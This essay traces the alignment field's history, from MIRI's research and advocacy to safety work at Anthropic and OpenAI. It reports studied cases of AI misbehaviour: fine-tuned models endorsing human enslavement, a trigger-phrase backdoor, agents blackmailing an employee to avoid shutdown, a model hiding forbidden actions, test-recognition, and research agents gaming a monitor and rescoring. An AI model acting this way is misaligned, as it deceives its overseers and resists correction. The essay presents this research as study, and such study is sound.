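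In 2025 Bengio also founded a nonprofit, LawZero, to develop what he calls Scientist AI, a system that would explain and predict the world without having goals of its own. This is close to the tool AI that Karnofsky defended in 2012. Yudkowsky replied to Karnofsky that a system which chooses what to tell people still needs a safe standard for choosing, and that objection applies to Scientist AI as well.

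Students have followed the professors into AI safety. Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of language models at Harvard, told Transformer that the subject is now a "super, super hot topic" in computer science and that universities have no shortage of people who want to work on it. Applications to MATS, a programme that pairs beginners with experienced safety researchers, rose about twentyfold in three years. But universities are short of computing power. Adam Gleave, who founded the research nonprofit FAR.AI, doesn't think academic computer science is set up to pay for work on the largest models. Krueger, the Montreal professor who remembered colleagues calling alignment fringe, says many researchers believe they have to join a company to study the best systems, although some company employees say they have little more access than academics.

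### Emergent misalignment

A small outside group can still find something the companies missed, as Jan Betley, Daniel Tan and colleagues did in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). Most of them worked at universities and nonprofits. Owain Evans, who led the project, had been a researcher at Bostrom's institute in Oxford.

The researchers further trained GPT-4o, a finished OpenAI model, on 6,000 short examples. In each one, a user asks for help with code, and the assistant supplies code with a security hole and doesn't mention the hole. The examples contain nothing about violence, politics or AI. They then asked the model ordinary questions on other subjects. Sometimes it answered that AI should enslave humans, or suggested that a bored user take a large dose of sleeping pills.

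Another AI model graded the answers. On eight questions that the researchers chose partly because they produced striking answers, the retrained GPT-4o gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, while the original model never did. On a broader set of questions that the researchers had fixed in advance, the retrained model's rate was about 6%.

The effect did not appear when the model was trained on 6,000 examples of secure code, or on the same insecure code when the user had said it was for a class on computer security. So the code alone was not responsible. The effect seems to have depended on the assistant quietly harming somebody who trusted it, as if the model had learned to play a character who would do that and then stayed in character. In another version, the model wrote insecure code only when a particular phrase appeared in the request. Without the phrase, it gave misaligned answers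 less than 0.1% of the time, so anyone who tested it without knowing the phrase would probably have missed the problem.

Other researchers quickly built on the result. Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues, several of them working through MATS, produced the same effect by training models on bad advice about medicine, finance and extreme sports. Their models gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time, and the effect appeared even in a model with half a billion weights. Researchers at OpenAI found a pattern of network activity that corresponded to a villainous character, and showed that training on a few hundred good examples was enough to restore normal behaviour.

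The finding fits MIRI's warning that training can give a system aims nobody intended. Yudkowsky nevertheless called it possibly the best AI news of the year so far, and said he would not have predicted it. If teaching a model to write bad code also makes it malicious, different kinds of good behaviour must be linked inside the model, and teaching it one kind may strengthen the others. The experiment shows this effect only for bad behaviour. It also used models deliberately trained on bad examples, so it is weaker evidence about normal training.

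### Insularity and speed

Many alignment researchers publish first on LessWrong or the Alignment Forum, where readers respond within hours, and some never send their work anywhere else. Researchers who work on alignment for a living still have to win the trust of existing members to join the Alignment Forum. Krueger, who has criticised this for years, asked researchers outside universities why they did not publish in the usual places. They said they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, didn't know how to write machine-learning papers, or were too busy.

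Transformer connects this to the sources of funding. Coefficient Giving, Transformer's own main funder, has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on advanced AI. METR hired people who had worked for Coefficient Giving and other organisations close to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with the money available. Christiano's spouse was a senior AI adviser at Coefficient Giving. Many safety researchers in the San Francisco area have friends or partners at the companies they study. Transformer's sources thought people generally handled these conflicts in good faith, but a few shared opinions can still determine what the whole field works on. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has called the enthusiasm for mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out a network's internal mechanisms, "misguided", and blames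 the tastes of Anthropic's leaders and of grant-makers. Academics who study language complain that newcomers keep rediscovering their methods.

One group of critics compared research on scheming, in which an AI secretly works against its developers, with attempts 50 years ago to teach apes to talk. The ape researchers badly wanted the apes to succeed and read too much into a few impressive examples. The critics wanted better experiments on scheming because they believed it was a serious risk.

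Researchers who study bias, surveillance and other existing harms have a broader complaint. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) reports that they see alignment researchers as a closed circle, mostly highly educated white men, who draw money and attention away from people whom AI is already hurting. Alignment researchers reply that their critics dismiss the danger with insults instead of arguments. Bristow and colleagues think the picture of two camps is largely a caricature, since both groups want stronger regulation and neither trusts AI companies to take responsibility without it.

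The usual defence is that AI moves too fast for journals. Even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, and Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, told Transformer that three months at the frontier of AI is like three years elsewhere. Peer review in machine learning also works poorly. So many reviewers were handing papers to ChatGPT that one of the main conferences expanded its ethics rules to condemn the practice. Most machine-learning researchers, inside and outside safety, now post their papers online before peer review.

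Research on emergent misalignment is a good example of the benefits of publishing quickly. Betley and his colleagues posted their paper in February 2025, and other groups had extended it by June. *Nature* didn't publish a version until January 2026, so waiting for the journal would have delayed the field by most of a year. The work could move quickly without losing much scrutiny because the researchers released their training examples, which let anyone with a modest budget repeat the experiment.

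A sceptical academic cannot rerun the analysis of Anthropic's internal data in METR's reviews, or see the passages that Anthropic removed. Readers have to take METR's conclusions on trust, much as MIRI's supporters had to trust MIRI about its private research after 2018. METR's readers have somewhat better grounds for trust, since METR publishes its reasoning where it can and has twice told Anthropic that its case was inadequate.

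## Safety teams inside the AI companies, 2021 to 2026

Since about 2021, safety teams at the AI companies have become the main source of experimental evidence about alignment because they have better access to the models. Anthropic's researchers can look inside a model, compare versions saved at different stages of training, and retrain one to see whether a fix works, while an outside group such as METR has to ask Anthropic for access.

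Money explains much of the shift. Less than a decade ago, a university could afford the handful of graphics chips needed to train a language model. A frontier model in 2025 required more than 100,000 chips and hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the publication Transformer. The companies also pay far better than universities. The average computer science PhD stipend is about a fifth of the median salary of OpenAI's technical staff.

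### Anthropic's case for building frontier models

Dario Amodei and Chris Olah, two of the four advisers who had reviewed MIRI's mathematics for Open Philanthropy, left OpenAI and founded Anthropic with several colleagues in 2021. In *Core views on AI safety* (2023), the company explained why people who feared AI would build it. It argued that the most serious problems might appear only in systems close to human ability, and that some safety methods, such as debate, work only with large models. It also argued that researchers need to see how a method's effects change as models grow, and that if large models are very dangerous, convincing evidence of this will probably have to come from the models themselves.

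Anthropic acknowledged that its research might speed up the release of dangerous technology. But it thought that vital research would go much more slowly if the most careful researchers worked only with systems far behind the frontier. It trained the first version of its model Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research before selling it.

Soares and Fallenstein had wanted theory first because they thought testing could not establish safety. Anthropic thought that people who theorized without experiments would miss large problems and worry about others that never arose. It also planned for the possibility that alignment was insoluble, in which case it would gather evidence that safety methods fail and "sound the alarm". It admitted that, even then, AI might seem safe until somebody built a very powerful system.

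This is a good argument for doing safety research on the strongest models, but a weaker one for starting another company to build them, since that adds to the competition. Amodei answers that Anthropic can get its rivals to copy its good practices. He asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies then become much more interested in that practice. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz liked the tactic but objected that Anthropic also encourages its rivals to race towards superintelligence.

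Anthropic hired people from the organisations that had previously led the field. Evan Hubinger, who compared 11 alignment proposals while at MIRI, joined the company. Jan Leike came from OpenAI in 2024, and Karnofsky and Carlsmith, both formerly of Open Philanthropy, joined in 2025.

### Old worries become experiments

At MIRI, Hubinger had worried that a network might develop a goal of its own and behave well only because it was still in training. At Anthropic, his team studied this with "model organisms", models that researchers deliberately give a fault to examine it. In 2024 the team reported that deceptive behaviour it had trained into models could survive standard safety training.

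Another experiment resembled MIRI's shutdown problem. Anthropic's researchers gave AI agents control of email accounts in imaginary companies. In the best-known case, the agent learned that an employee named Kyle was having an affair and was about to shut it down. Models from many developers sometimes blackmailed him. One reasoned that it could not pursue its main goal, serving American interests, if it was switched off. Omohundro and Bostrom had predicted this kind of reasoning, which is known as instrumental convergence.

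Anthropic had designed the scenario to tempt the model, so the result is weak evidence of how often such behaviour would occur in ordinary use. A member of Anthropic's alignment team told the journalist Gideon Lewis-Kraus that the point was to have something to describe to policymakers, with results "visceral enough to land with people" (reposted in Willison 2026).

### Teaching Claude why

In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues investigated what caused the blackmail and how to train it away. Their co-authors included Leike, Olah, Hubinger and Sam Marks, one of the winners of ARC's prize contest. The researchers considered whether Anthropic's safety training had accidentally rewarded such behaviour, whether other training had caused bad side effects, and whether the safety training had left a gap.

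They concluded that the misbehavior came mainly from a gap in Claude 4's safety training, nearly all of which consisted of ordinary chats where the model had no tools. In unfamiliar situations where it acted as an agent, the model seemed to treat the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and to behave as AIs in stories often do. In one test, it misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, as if it were no longer playing the character that safety training had given it.

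The researchers then trained versions of Claude Sonnet 4 on different data, put each one in scenarios that tempted it to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame somebody for a crime, and measured how often it did so. Sonnet 4 and the other model they used, Claude Haiku 4.5, had been trained on text collected before Anthropic published the blackmail scenario, so that text could not have described it. The amounts of data are in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

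| Extra training | Amount of data | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Examples of an AI resisting very similar temptations | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also explains its ethical reasons | about 30 million | about 3% |
| A larger set of these | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to people who face ethical dilemmas of their own | 3 million | about 1% |

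In the last row's training examples, Claude only talks to a user who could achieve a reasonable goal by breaking a rule or avoiding oversight. Claude itself takes no action and faces no dilemma. Surprisingly, this training worked as well as 28 times as much data closely modeled on the test, and the resulting model did better on a separate, broader audit.

The quality of the answers mattered a great deal. Claude had drafted each piece of advice and then rewritten it to fit its "constitution", Anthropic's long statement of how it wants Claude to behave and why. When the researchers skipped the rewriting, the rate of misaligned actions was 19%.

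Researchers also tried teaching the constitution directly, by training a model on documents about it and on stories about admirable AIs. Many of the stories described ordinary difficult conversations, and none centered on blackmail. Training on a large set of both reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The benefit lasted through later reinforcement learning on tasks that teach a model to avoid harm. But the models still gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what "you" believe, so they had not fully adopted the character.

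Training on near-copies of the test can also make a model look safe without changing its behavior much elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained partly this way, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had the newer training.

Sonnet 4.5 had also become good at recognising tests, a problem Google DeepMind's interpretability team describes in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the network activity associated with this recognition, the model misbehaved about 8% of the time. A model may therefore score zero for misbehaviour partly because it recognises the test.

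OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* found a different pattern in the company's own models. Models that often reason about what a test is looking for respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models with better test scores still tended to behave better in real use. So recognising a test can distort the result in either direction, but tests remain useful for comparing models.

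Kutasov and colleagues wrote that their methods would not stop a model from learning to cheat if its other training rewarded cheating, and that Anthropic still could not rule out situations in which Claude would choose to do something catastrophic. Jack Lindsey, of Anthropic's interpretability team, was less encouraging about alignment training in general, writing in December that it "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts (*Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey 2026). *Teaching Claude Why* shows that good training data can do better, but Lindsey was writing seven months later, when Anthropic already used those methods.

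### AI agents as alignment researchers

Christiano had expected AI to speed up alignment research before it became catastrophically dangerous, and in 2023 Leike and Ilya Sutskever built a team at OpenAI around the idea. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, tested how far it works for problems that researchers can already measure. They chose ten, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief) and reward hacking. For each problem, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, in repeated rounds:

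1. An agent reads a survey of earlier research and the other agents' results, then proposes a training method.
2. It writes a short paper describing the method before it sees any result, so that it cannot change its story afterwards.
3. A monitoring model checks the code and rejects any method that uses test questions or copies the answers of a stronger model.
4. The agent trains a small open model for about 30 minutes on one chip.
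5. A separate program scores the trained model on three to five tests and posts the score for all the agents to see.

For each test, the program calculates

share of the gap closed = (score after − score before) / (1 − score before)

where 1 is a perfect score. If a model was honest in 40% of cases before training and 70% afterwards, the method has closed half the gap. The overall score is the geometric mean of these shares, which is zero if the model fails to improve on even one test. An agent therefore could not win by doing brilliantly on one test and ignoring the others.

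The best methods closed between 26% (sycophancy) and 96% (reward hacking) of the gap, with 82% for deception. On a further test that the agents did not know about, the top method beat the untrained model on all ten problems. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger.

For comparison, 28 people with experience in AI safety research each spent up to eight hours developing an idea. Together they covered seven of the ten problems, and the agents beat the best human idea on all seven after an average of 6.4 hours. But the people never saw how their ideas scored and could not improve them, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts and so was partly luck. Chen and colleagues did not regard it as a direct comparison. The agents did equally well whether or not they started from a human idea, which is better evidence of their ability. They cost about $4 an hour, while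 the researchers paid people $150 an hour.

For all ten problems, the methods that produced these improvements also made models worse at following instructions, by about 10 to 12 percentage points in five cases. These methods still passed the check on general ability because it could not reliably distinguish a drop of that size from chance. The researchers later gave the paper a more modest title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, which dropped the word "reliably".

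In a smaller study, a Claude Sonnet 5 agent worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the agent had raised the model's score on an automated audit of the ten problems to 65%. The released Opus 4.8, with Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. The agent's best solution used only about 2,400 training examples. However, the early version had already received some alignment training, and the agent had been optimising for the same audit. Nobody checked whether the improvement would last through extensive further training on other tasks.

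The researchers also caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most often an agent resubmitted the same model to try to get a higher score by chance, but some agents copied the format of a test or worded a forbidden plan so that the reviewer would approve it. None of the cheating produced a winning method, though the researchers pointed out that these agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

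*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that the larger plan, in which each generation of AI helps to show that the next one is safe, could go catastrophically wrong even if no AI is secretly working against its developers. Agents could produce a persuasive but mistaken argument that a dangerous model is safe if people can't tell good research from bad. Chen and colleagues avoided this difficulty by choosing problems where a test settles whether a fix works. An earlier Anthropic experiment took much the same approach to a harder problem, how to train a model when its supervisor is weaker than it is. Nine agents almost matched the result of training on correct answers, at a cost of about $18,000, but the researchers could measure this only because they had the correct answers, which nobody has in the cases that ARC's diamond problem concerns.

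### What the experiments mean for MIRI's predictions

MIRI's arguments about instrumental convergence look better than they did in 2016. Language models sometimes reason that they must avoid shutdown to achieve a goal, although no one at Anthropic wrote a goal of survival into them. But if Kutasov and colleagues are right about the cause, the model was acting out a role it had learned from fiction. Training on a few million tokens of ethical advice was enough to change that role. Yudkowsky compared training an AI to accept correction with teaching it that 222 + 222 = 555, which seems too pessimistic for the models of 2025 and 2026.

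He had also predicted that good behaviour would carry over to new situations much less well than ability would. The evidence supports him more on this point. Training examples that closely matched the test had little effect outside it, and Lindsey's remark suggests that this happens often. Lindsey also reported that Claude had attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up actions it was not allowed to take. Researchers have found, by trial and error, some kinds of training that carry over better, but they don't fully understand why these work.

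MIRI's reply to encouraging results is that good behaviour in current models shows little about models that could take over, because a model that cannot take over has little to gain by betraying its makers. Anthropic partly agrees. Kutasov and colleagues wrote that models were not yet capable enough for failures such as blackmail to be catastrophic, and that nobody knew whether their own methods would keep working. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger (2025) was still very worried about future models, though he called most current language models "pretty well aligned" and said he would probably trust the considered values of one of them, Claude 3 Opus, over those of an average person.

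If both sides expect today's models to behave fairly well, their good behavior cannot settle the argument. Neither side appears to have named an observation that would. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that a failure to find working safety methods would be evidence for the pessimists, but it did not define failure by any threshold. MIRI has not said what result from a model too weak to take over would persuade it that a stronger model was safe.

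Ngo discussed the difficulty with the head of Anthropic's scalable oversight team, who described a plan in which developers build increasingly capable systems, none of which takes over. Ngo objected that the developers would have no reliable way to tell how close they were to a takeover, so the plan could seem to be working until it failed. He suggested asking instead whether each new system gains more power for itself than people gain from using it. He compared the developers to the British governor of India, who stayed in control of a vastly larger population only while it remained divided. But he acknowledged that control would be hard to define, so no one can yet measure his criterion.

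Research on models' internals could supply better evidence because it does not depend on the models' behavior. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, an interpretability company, estimated that about 90% of the neuron directions he examined in one large language model have one main function. Many researchers had thought that networks mixed unrelated concepts in ways that would be very hard to untangle. In *I Can See Everything*, Mowshowitz judged the work important but overpraised, and interpreted Yudkowsky's reaction to mean that Yudkowsky now thought doom slightly less likely. That suggests evidence can reduce Yudkowsky's pessimism, but it does not show how much evidence it would take to change his mind.

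### What the companies allow people to know

Jacob Hilton, who worked at OpenAI from 2018 to 2023, told Transformer that researchers there once had room for work with no obvious commercial use. From about 2022 the companies became stricter about what staff could publish. A former OpenAI employee described an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who searched papers for unflattering implications. He said their comments were mostly about appearances, and that people avoided projects they did not expect to be able to publish. Another former researcher said OpenAI set a much lower bar for claims about AI's benefits than about its drawbacks.

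The companies do publish embarrassing results, including the blackmail experiment. Transformer's explanation is that warnings can also help a company's business if it presents itself as the responsible developer that has to build the technology before somebody worse does. Money and status may affect even sincere researchers. One researcher outside the companies argued that both gradually change what people believe, and that intelligent people merely find cleverer justifications.

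Commercial pressure is easier to see in company policy. In 2023 Anthropic said it planned to commit to building more powerful models only if it could meet certain safety standards. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the third version of its policy dropped the promise to slow down or stop on its own. Critics also pointed to a letter in which Anthropic told Congress that incidents of Claude hacking strangers resulted from a misconfiguration and were not evidence of misaligned goals, a position it later backed away from. Amodei replied with examples of costly decisions, such as delaying a model called Mythos and refusing to sell to Chinese companies. Mowshowitz agreed that these had cost Anthropic a lot, but he thought circumstances had forced some of them.

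Outside assessors do not entirely solve the problem. OpenAI signed agreements with four of them in November 2026. Mowshowitz reported in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that one of them, Apollo Research, can publish what it learns from talking to OpenAI's staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may tell readers so. Some former OpenAI safety researchers considered the conditions unacceptable.

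### Departures and dissent

In July 2023 OpenAI promised Leike and Sutskever's team a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. The team was supposed to solve the alignment of superintelligence within four years. Both men left in May 2024, and OpenAI broke up the team. Leike wrote that the team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance, had resigned in April because he no longer trusted OpenAI to behave responsibly. He refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected to lose most of his family's wealth as a result. OpenAI later released former employees from such agreements.

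That October OpenAI also closed the group that advised it on whether it and the world were ready for advanced AI. Ngo left soon afterwards, and has said he could have stayed, but with much less freedom in his research. He thinks most of the benefit of his and Kokotajlo's time at OpenAI came from learning firsthand how to deal with people whose interests conflicted with their own. He also thinks most of the alignment researchers there became worse at this.

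Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's research on safeguards against misuse, resigned in February 2026 and wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions. Later that year, the company moved more than 100 additional employees, including some senior technical leaders, to safety and security work and postponed training its next model from November to January, as Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety work*. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. He made the decision himself, and no outside body could have required it or can stop him from reversing it.

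## MIRI's turn to public advocacy, 2022 to 2025

On March 29, 2023, *TIME* magazine published *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*, in which Yudkowsky (2023) asked governments to stop the training of powerful AI models everywhere. The open letter that Bengio had signed that month called for a pause of at least six months, which Yudkowsky considered far too short. AI had taken more than 60 years to reach its abilities at the time, and he thought making superhuman AI safe enough not to kill everyone could easily take half that long.

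In the TIME article, Yudkowsky accepted that people could in principle survive building something much smarter than themselves, but he thought it would take careful preparation, new scientific insights, and probably AI less opaque than today's neural networks.

Yudkowsky wanted an indefinite ban on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. Under his proposal, governments would shut down the large chip clusters used for training, track every GPU sold, and cap the computing power anyone could use to train a model. They would lower the cap over the years because better algorithms let developers train equally capable models with less computation. He said he might exempt AI trained only to solve problems in biology, but would drop the exemption if it complicated matters at all.

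The part about enforcement caused the most argument. Yudkowsky wanted countries in the agreement to be "willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" if a country outside it was building a cluster. He also wanted nuclear powers to accept some risk of a nuclear exchange to prevent large training runs. He later said that he had not proposed nuclear strikes, but that the threat of an airstrike should apply even to countries with nuclear weapons.

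One reader on a forum for effective altruists wrote that the plan made sense for somebody who was more than 99% sure of doom, but was "absolutely insane" for anyone who put the risk below 20%. Another replied that even a 15% risk of extinction should frighten people far more than nuclear war. Whether the plan made sense also depended on how likely an airstrike was to start a nuclear war and how much the policy would reduce the danger from AI, and a critic asked for both figures. Yudkowsky's defenders said he was only being frank about what it would mean to treat advanced AI like nuclear weapons, and they expected diplomacy and sanctions to come before any attack.

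According to the *April 2024 Newsletter* (Stewart, 2024), the article was the most viewed page on *TIME*'s website for a week and prompted a question at a White House press briefing.

### Why MIRI put policy first

Malo Bourgon, previously MIRI's chief operating officer, took over from Soares as chief executive in late 2023, and Soares became president. In January 2024 Bourgon said MIRI's new first priority would be to work for an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. Public communication would support that goal, and research would probably come third.

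MIRI's leaders had lost hope that anyone would solve alignment in time. They thought the whole field, including MIRI, had made little progress, and that most other researchers were avoiding the central difficulties. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some of them more than they expected, and suggested that people might need few or no new algorithms to build an AI that could destroy the world. In a poll of most of MIRI's researchers in autumn 2023, the median estimate was that AGI would arrive in nine years, although one person said 52.

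For years they had thought a technical solution was more likely than a worldwide agreement, which would be very hard to reach and enforce. The reaction to the *TIME* article and to the warnings from Hinton and Bengio changed their minds. In December 2023, Bourgon was one of sixteen people invited to a US Senate forum on doomsday risks from AI. Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer opened it by asking everyone for their "p(doom)", the probability they gave to an AI catastrophe. This was good evidence that politicians would listen, but much weaker evidence that they would stop the AI industry. MIRI thought its policy work was "very unlikely to save us", and chose it because every other plan looked worse. It also hoped to lay the groundwork for stronger action if a smaller AI disaster later alarmed governments.

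Soares and Yudkowsky, unusually, wanted people to use the extra time to enhance human intelligence, for example by running copies of human minds on computers, and then leave alignment to the smarter people who resulted. They did not think humans should attempt it at their present level of intelligence.

Lisa Thiergart, who managed MIRI's research, disagreed with the new priorities, and MIRI printed her objection in a footnote to the update. She agreed that MIRI could help bring about regulation in the short term, but thought it could contribute more through research in the longer run. She wanted MIRI to hire more people to run experiments and to work on safety standards, including how regulators could properly use measurements of AI models. She thought technical arguments aimed at government science advisers, regulators and decision-makers in AI companies were more badly needed than philosophical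 arguments aimed at the public. She also expected more from building a consensus among researchers than from regulation in the next one to three years. Her plan depended much more on MIRI's standing with researchers than MIRI's adopted plan did.

### A blunt message for governments

In May 2024, MIRI published a communications strategy by Gretta Duleba, who managed its communications team (MIRI, 2024). She wrote that the objective was to persuade the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. Her smaller request was for governments and companies to build an "off-switch", meaning international controls over computing power, and procedures for using them, that would let governments halt dangerous AI development later if they decided to.

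MIRI mainly wanted to reach policymakers and their advisers, especially advisers with national security experience. It also wanted to reach voters. It did not expect to convince a large majority of recognised AI experts and did not think it had to. It still meant to argue with technical people, because only they could hold its claims to a high standard.

Several people had advised Duleba to be more diplomatic. She answered that plenty of organisations already were, and that many of their staff privately agreed with MIRI but said something weaker in public. She also thought that only the full message could persuade politicians to do anything so drastic. MIRI would leave it to others to protest and to demonstrate frightening AI abilities. It also did not want to make Yudkowsky more famous, since it already had too little of his time, and it hoped to find another spokesperson.

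MIRI's communications team started 2024 with two people and hired three more by the end of April. In *MIRI Communications Team 2024 Recap*, Howe wrote that he was surprised by how much his colleagues disagreed about what would persuade people. MIRI's senior staff knew the many ways clever readers misunderstand its arguments, while some of the new writers had taught difficult subjects to ordinary audiences. Each group often doubted that the other's approach would work. By spring, Duleba considered these disagreements a major obstacle to publishing anything. A new website missed its planned launch dates that year, and some of the team were disappointed by how little they had written for the public. Yudkowsky and Soares published their book in 2025.

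### The end of the agent foundations team

In mid-2024 MIRI announced that its agent foundations team, which included Scott Garrabrant, would leave at the end of June to continue as independent researchers. Soares and Yudkowsky had set up the team but become increasingly doubtful that such work would produce significant results in time. Before choosing a complete separation, MIRI considered giving the researchers a different focus or letting them raise their own money while MIRI remained their legal sponsor.

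In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, Demski (2024) wrote that MIRI had "eliminated" the team. He had been out of a job for a little over a month, and had spent much of his research time in the first half of the year discussing the decision and then looking for money and work. He asked readers to support him through monthly subscriptions. People inside and outside MIRI had told him to continue much the same research, and he did, publishing *Understanding Trust* with Hsia and Rapoport the following year.

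Demski was also tired of doing secret research. MIRI's staff had always assumed that something would happen if they made a good enough discovery, but he never found out what. He thought secrecy had slowed the work considerably by depriving it of outside feedback, whereas Soares had argued in 2018 that privacy would help researchers think.

One reader of the announcement asked why an organisation that wanted a pause would stop funding the research the pause was meant to make time for. A MIRI staff member replied that MIRI still sponsored some alignment research. Its leaders did not have enough hope in agent foundations to keep supporting it themselves, though the staff member thought the world was better off with such research. Another reader had drafted an open letter against the decision. After talking to the team, this reader concluded that the researchers would do better in an organisation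 that believed in their work, and spent several weeks trying to find them a new sponsor.

### The draft international agreement

MIRI's technical governance team began in early 2024 with Thiergart and Peter Barnett, and Stewart reported that it hoped to grow to five to eight members by the end of the year. The team studied weaknesses in AI companies' own safety policies, and commented on draft rules from a US standards agency and on a proposal by four US senators. This technical work in support of regulation was part of what Thiergart had asked for.

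The MIRI Technical Governance Team published a draft treaty on November 18, 2025. Its *MIRI TGT Blog* describes the draft as an example of an international agreement to halt the advance towards superintelligence. The treaty would limit the scale of AI training, measured in computing operations, and restrict certain kinds of AI research.

A limit on training would not hold for long without the restrictions on research. In December the team published an analysis suggesting that the computation needed to match an existing model may fall as much as 60-fold a year. At that rate, better algorithms could bring a model that now needs 60 times the permitted computation within the limit in a year. If efficiency only tripled each year, as Epoch AI's data suggest for 2020 to 2025, this would take almost four years. Governments could keep lowering the limit, as Yudkowsky had proposed in *TIME*, but they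 would have to do so very quickly.

Inspectors would also need to know what people were using AI chips for, which the MIRI Technical Governance Team calls compute verification. In the weeks after the draft agreement came out, the team answered objections that member countries might run secret projects and that other countries might refuse to join. It compared the agreement to a defensive military coalition.

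The team and researchers on its fellowship programme were still working on verification methods in 2026. One idea is to limit the speed of the connections between chips. Training a large model requires many chips to exchange data constantly, so slow connections would make it impractical while leaving the chips usable for some other work. Another idea is for inspectors to use sealed areas inside chips, called trusted execution environments, to check what a computer is doing without seeing confidential data. The team also studied whether a cheat could escape detection by spreading one training run over many sites.

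### Praise, and Wei Dai's warning

Several readers welcomed MIRI's change of direction. The Existential Risk Observatory, which studies how to inform the public about such dangers, congratulated it and said that its own measurements of the *TIME* article's effect showed quite good results. Others thought MIRI was giving up too early. One reader estimated that only 10 to 20 people had ever tried an original approach to alignment, and argued that because many of them shared the same basic assumptions, their failure was weak evidence that nobody else could succeed. Another complained that MIRI had demoralised young people who might have worked on the problem, but was glad that many had stopped looking to Yudkowsky for solutions.

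Wei Dai, who had criticised MIRI's early plan to build a powerful AI, now worried about MIRI's message. In an exchange that Dai reposted under MIRI's update, Yudkowsky wrote that he no longer expected civilisation as it stands to solve alignment even with 30 to 50 years of hard work, partly because it could not tell real alignment work from bogus work. Dai answered that policymakers would then be unable to tell that Yudkowsky was right. He thought that if alignment appeared to advance in the next few years, and most people could not tell whether the progress was real, MIRI and its allies would lose too much credibility to make any other case against rushing ahead.

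A member of MIRI's staff replied that MIRI should say what it believed and accept the consequences if its predictions were bad. It would argue openly against progress it thought was illusory, and would treat real progress as a reason to be less sure about a shutdown. The staff member also pointed out that policymakers can see for themselves that alignment is unsolved and that experts disagree about how to solve it. Dai had suggested talking more about other dangers, such as people using AI they control to do terrible things. The staff member feared that this would encourage a race, because a government that believes people can control superintelligence has a reason to get it first.

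This was a fair answer to the charge that MIRI might be wrong, but a weaker one to Dai's main worry, because MIRI could be right and still lose its credibility if policymakers mistook illusory progress for the real thing. In *MIRI's communications strategy, with the public and with us*, Seth Herd wrote that he had come to think much of MIRI's case rests on the expectation that people under competitive pressure will do foolish things, even if alignment turns out to be fairly easy. That argument is less exposed to this danger because technical progress would weaken it less.

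### Cause or response

MIRI had lost most of its authority over alignment research before it turned to the public, so the turn to advocacy cannot have caused the original loss. Open Philanthropy's advisers rejected MIRI's research priorities in 2016. MIRI stopped publishing most of its new results in 2018 and admitted in 2020 that its main programme had failed. Christiano publicly declined to defer to Yudkowsky in June 2022, nine months before the *TIME* article. MIRI (2024) says in its end-of-year update that it began scaling back alignment research in late 2020 and 2021 and moving into communications and governance in 2023.

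MIRI's turn to advocacy does not seem to have been driven by a need for money. It had not run a formal fundraiser since 2019, when it was already spending more than $5 million a year, yet it expected to end 2024 with $16 million, enough for just over two years. It was also unsure whether the donors who had funded its research would fund advocacy.

MIRI said it turned to public advocacy because technical progress was slow and the public was receptive, and the dates fit those reasons. Its loss of influence may also have contributed indirectly. MIRI's leaders thought that most alignment researchers were working on the wrong problems, and by 2023 they had little power to redirect those researchers. If researchers had still taken their problems from MIRI, its leaders might have had more hope for technical work.

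MIRI's turn to advocacy probably made its central place in alignment research harder to regain, because after June 2024 it no longer employed the team behind its best-known mathematics. One critic who commented on that announcement thought MIRI's technical standing would matter for policy too, since AI companies could call its technical critics, such as Alex Turner, to testify before Congress against a shutdown. If the United States did impose a shutdown, the critic expected many AI researchers who considered MIRI discredited to take jobs in countries that had not.

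## How researchers received If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies

Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a short book for general readers, on September 16, 2025, and answered objections at much greater length online. They claim that if any company or group builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques and knowledge, "then everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die." They were not worried about the AI of 2025 and did not forecast when anyone would build something more dangerous.

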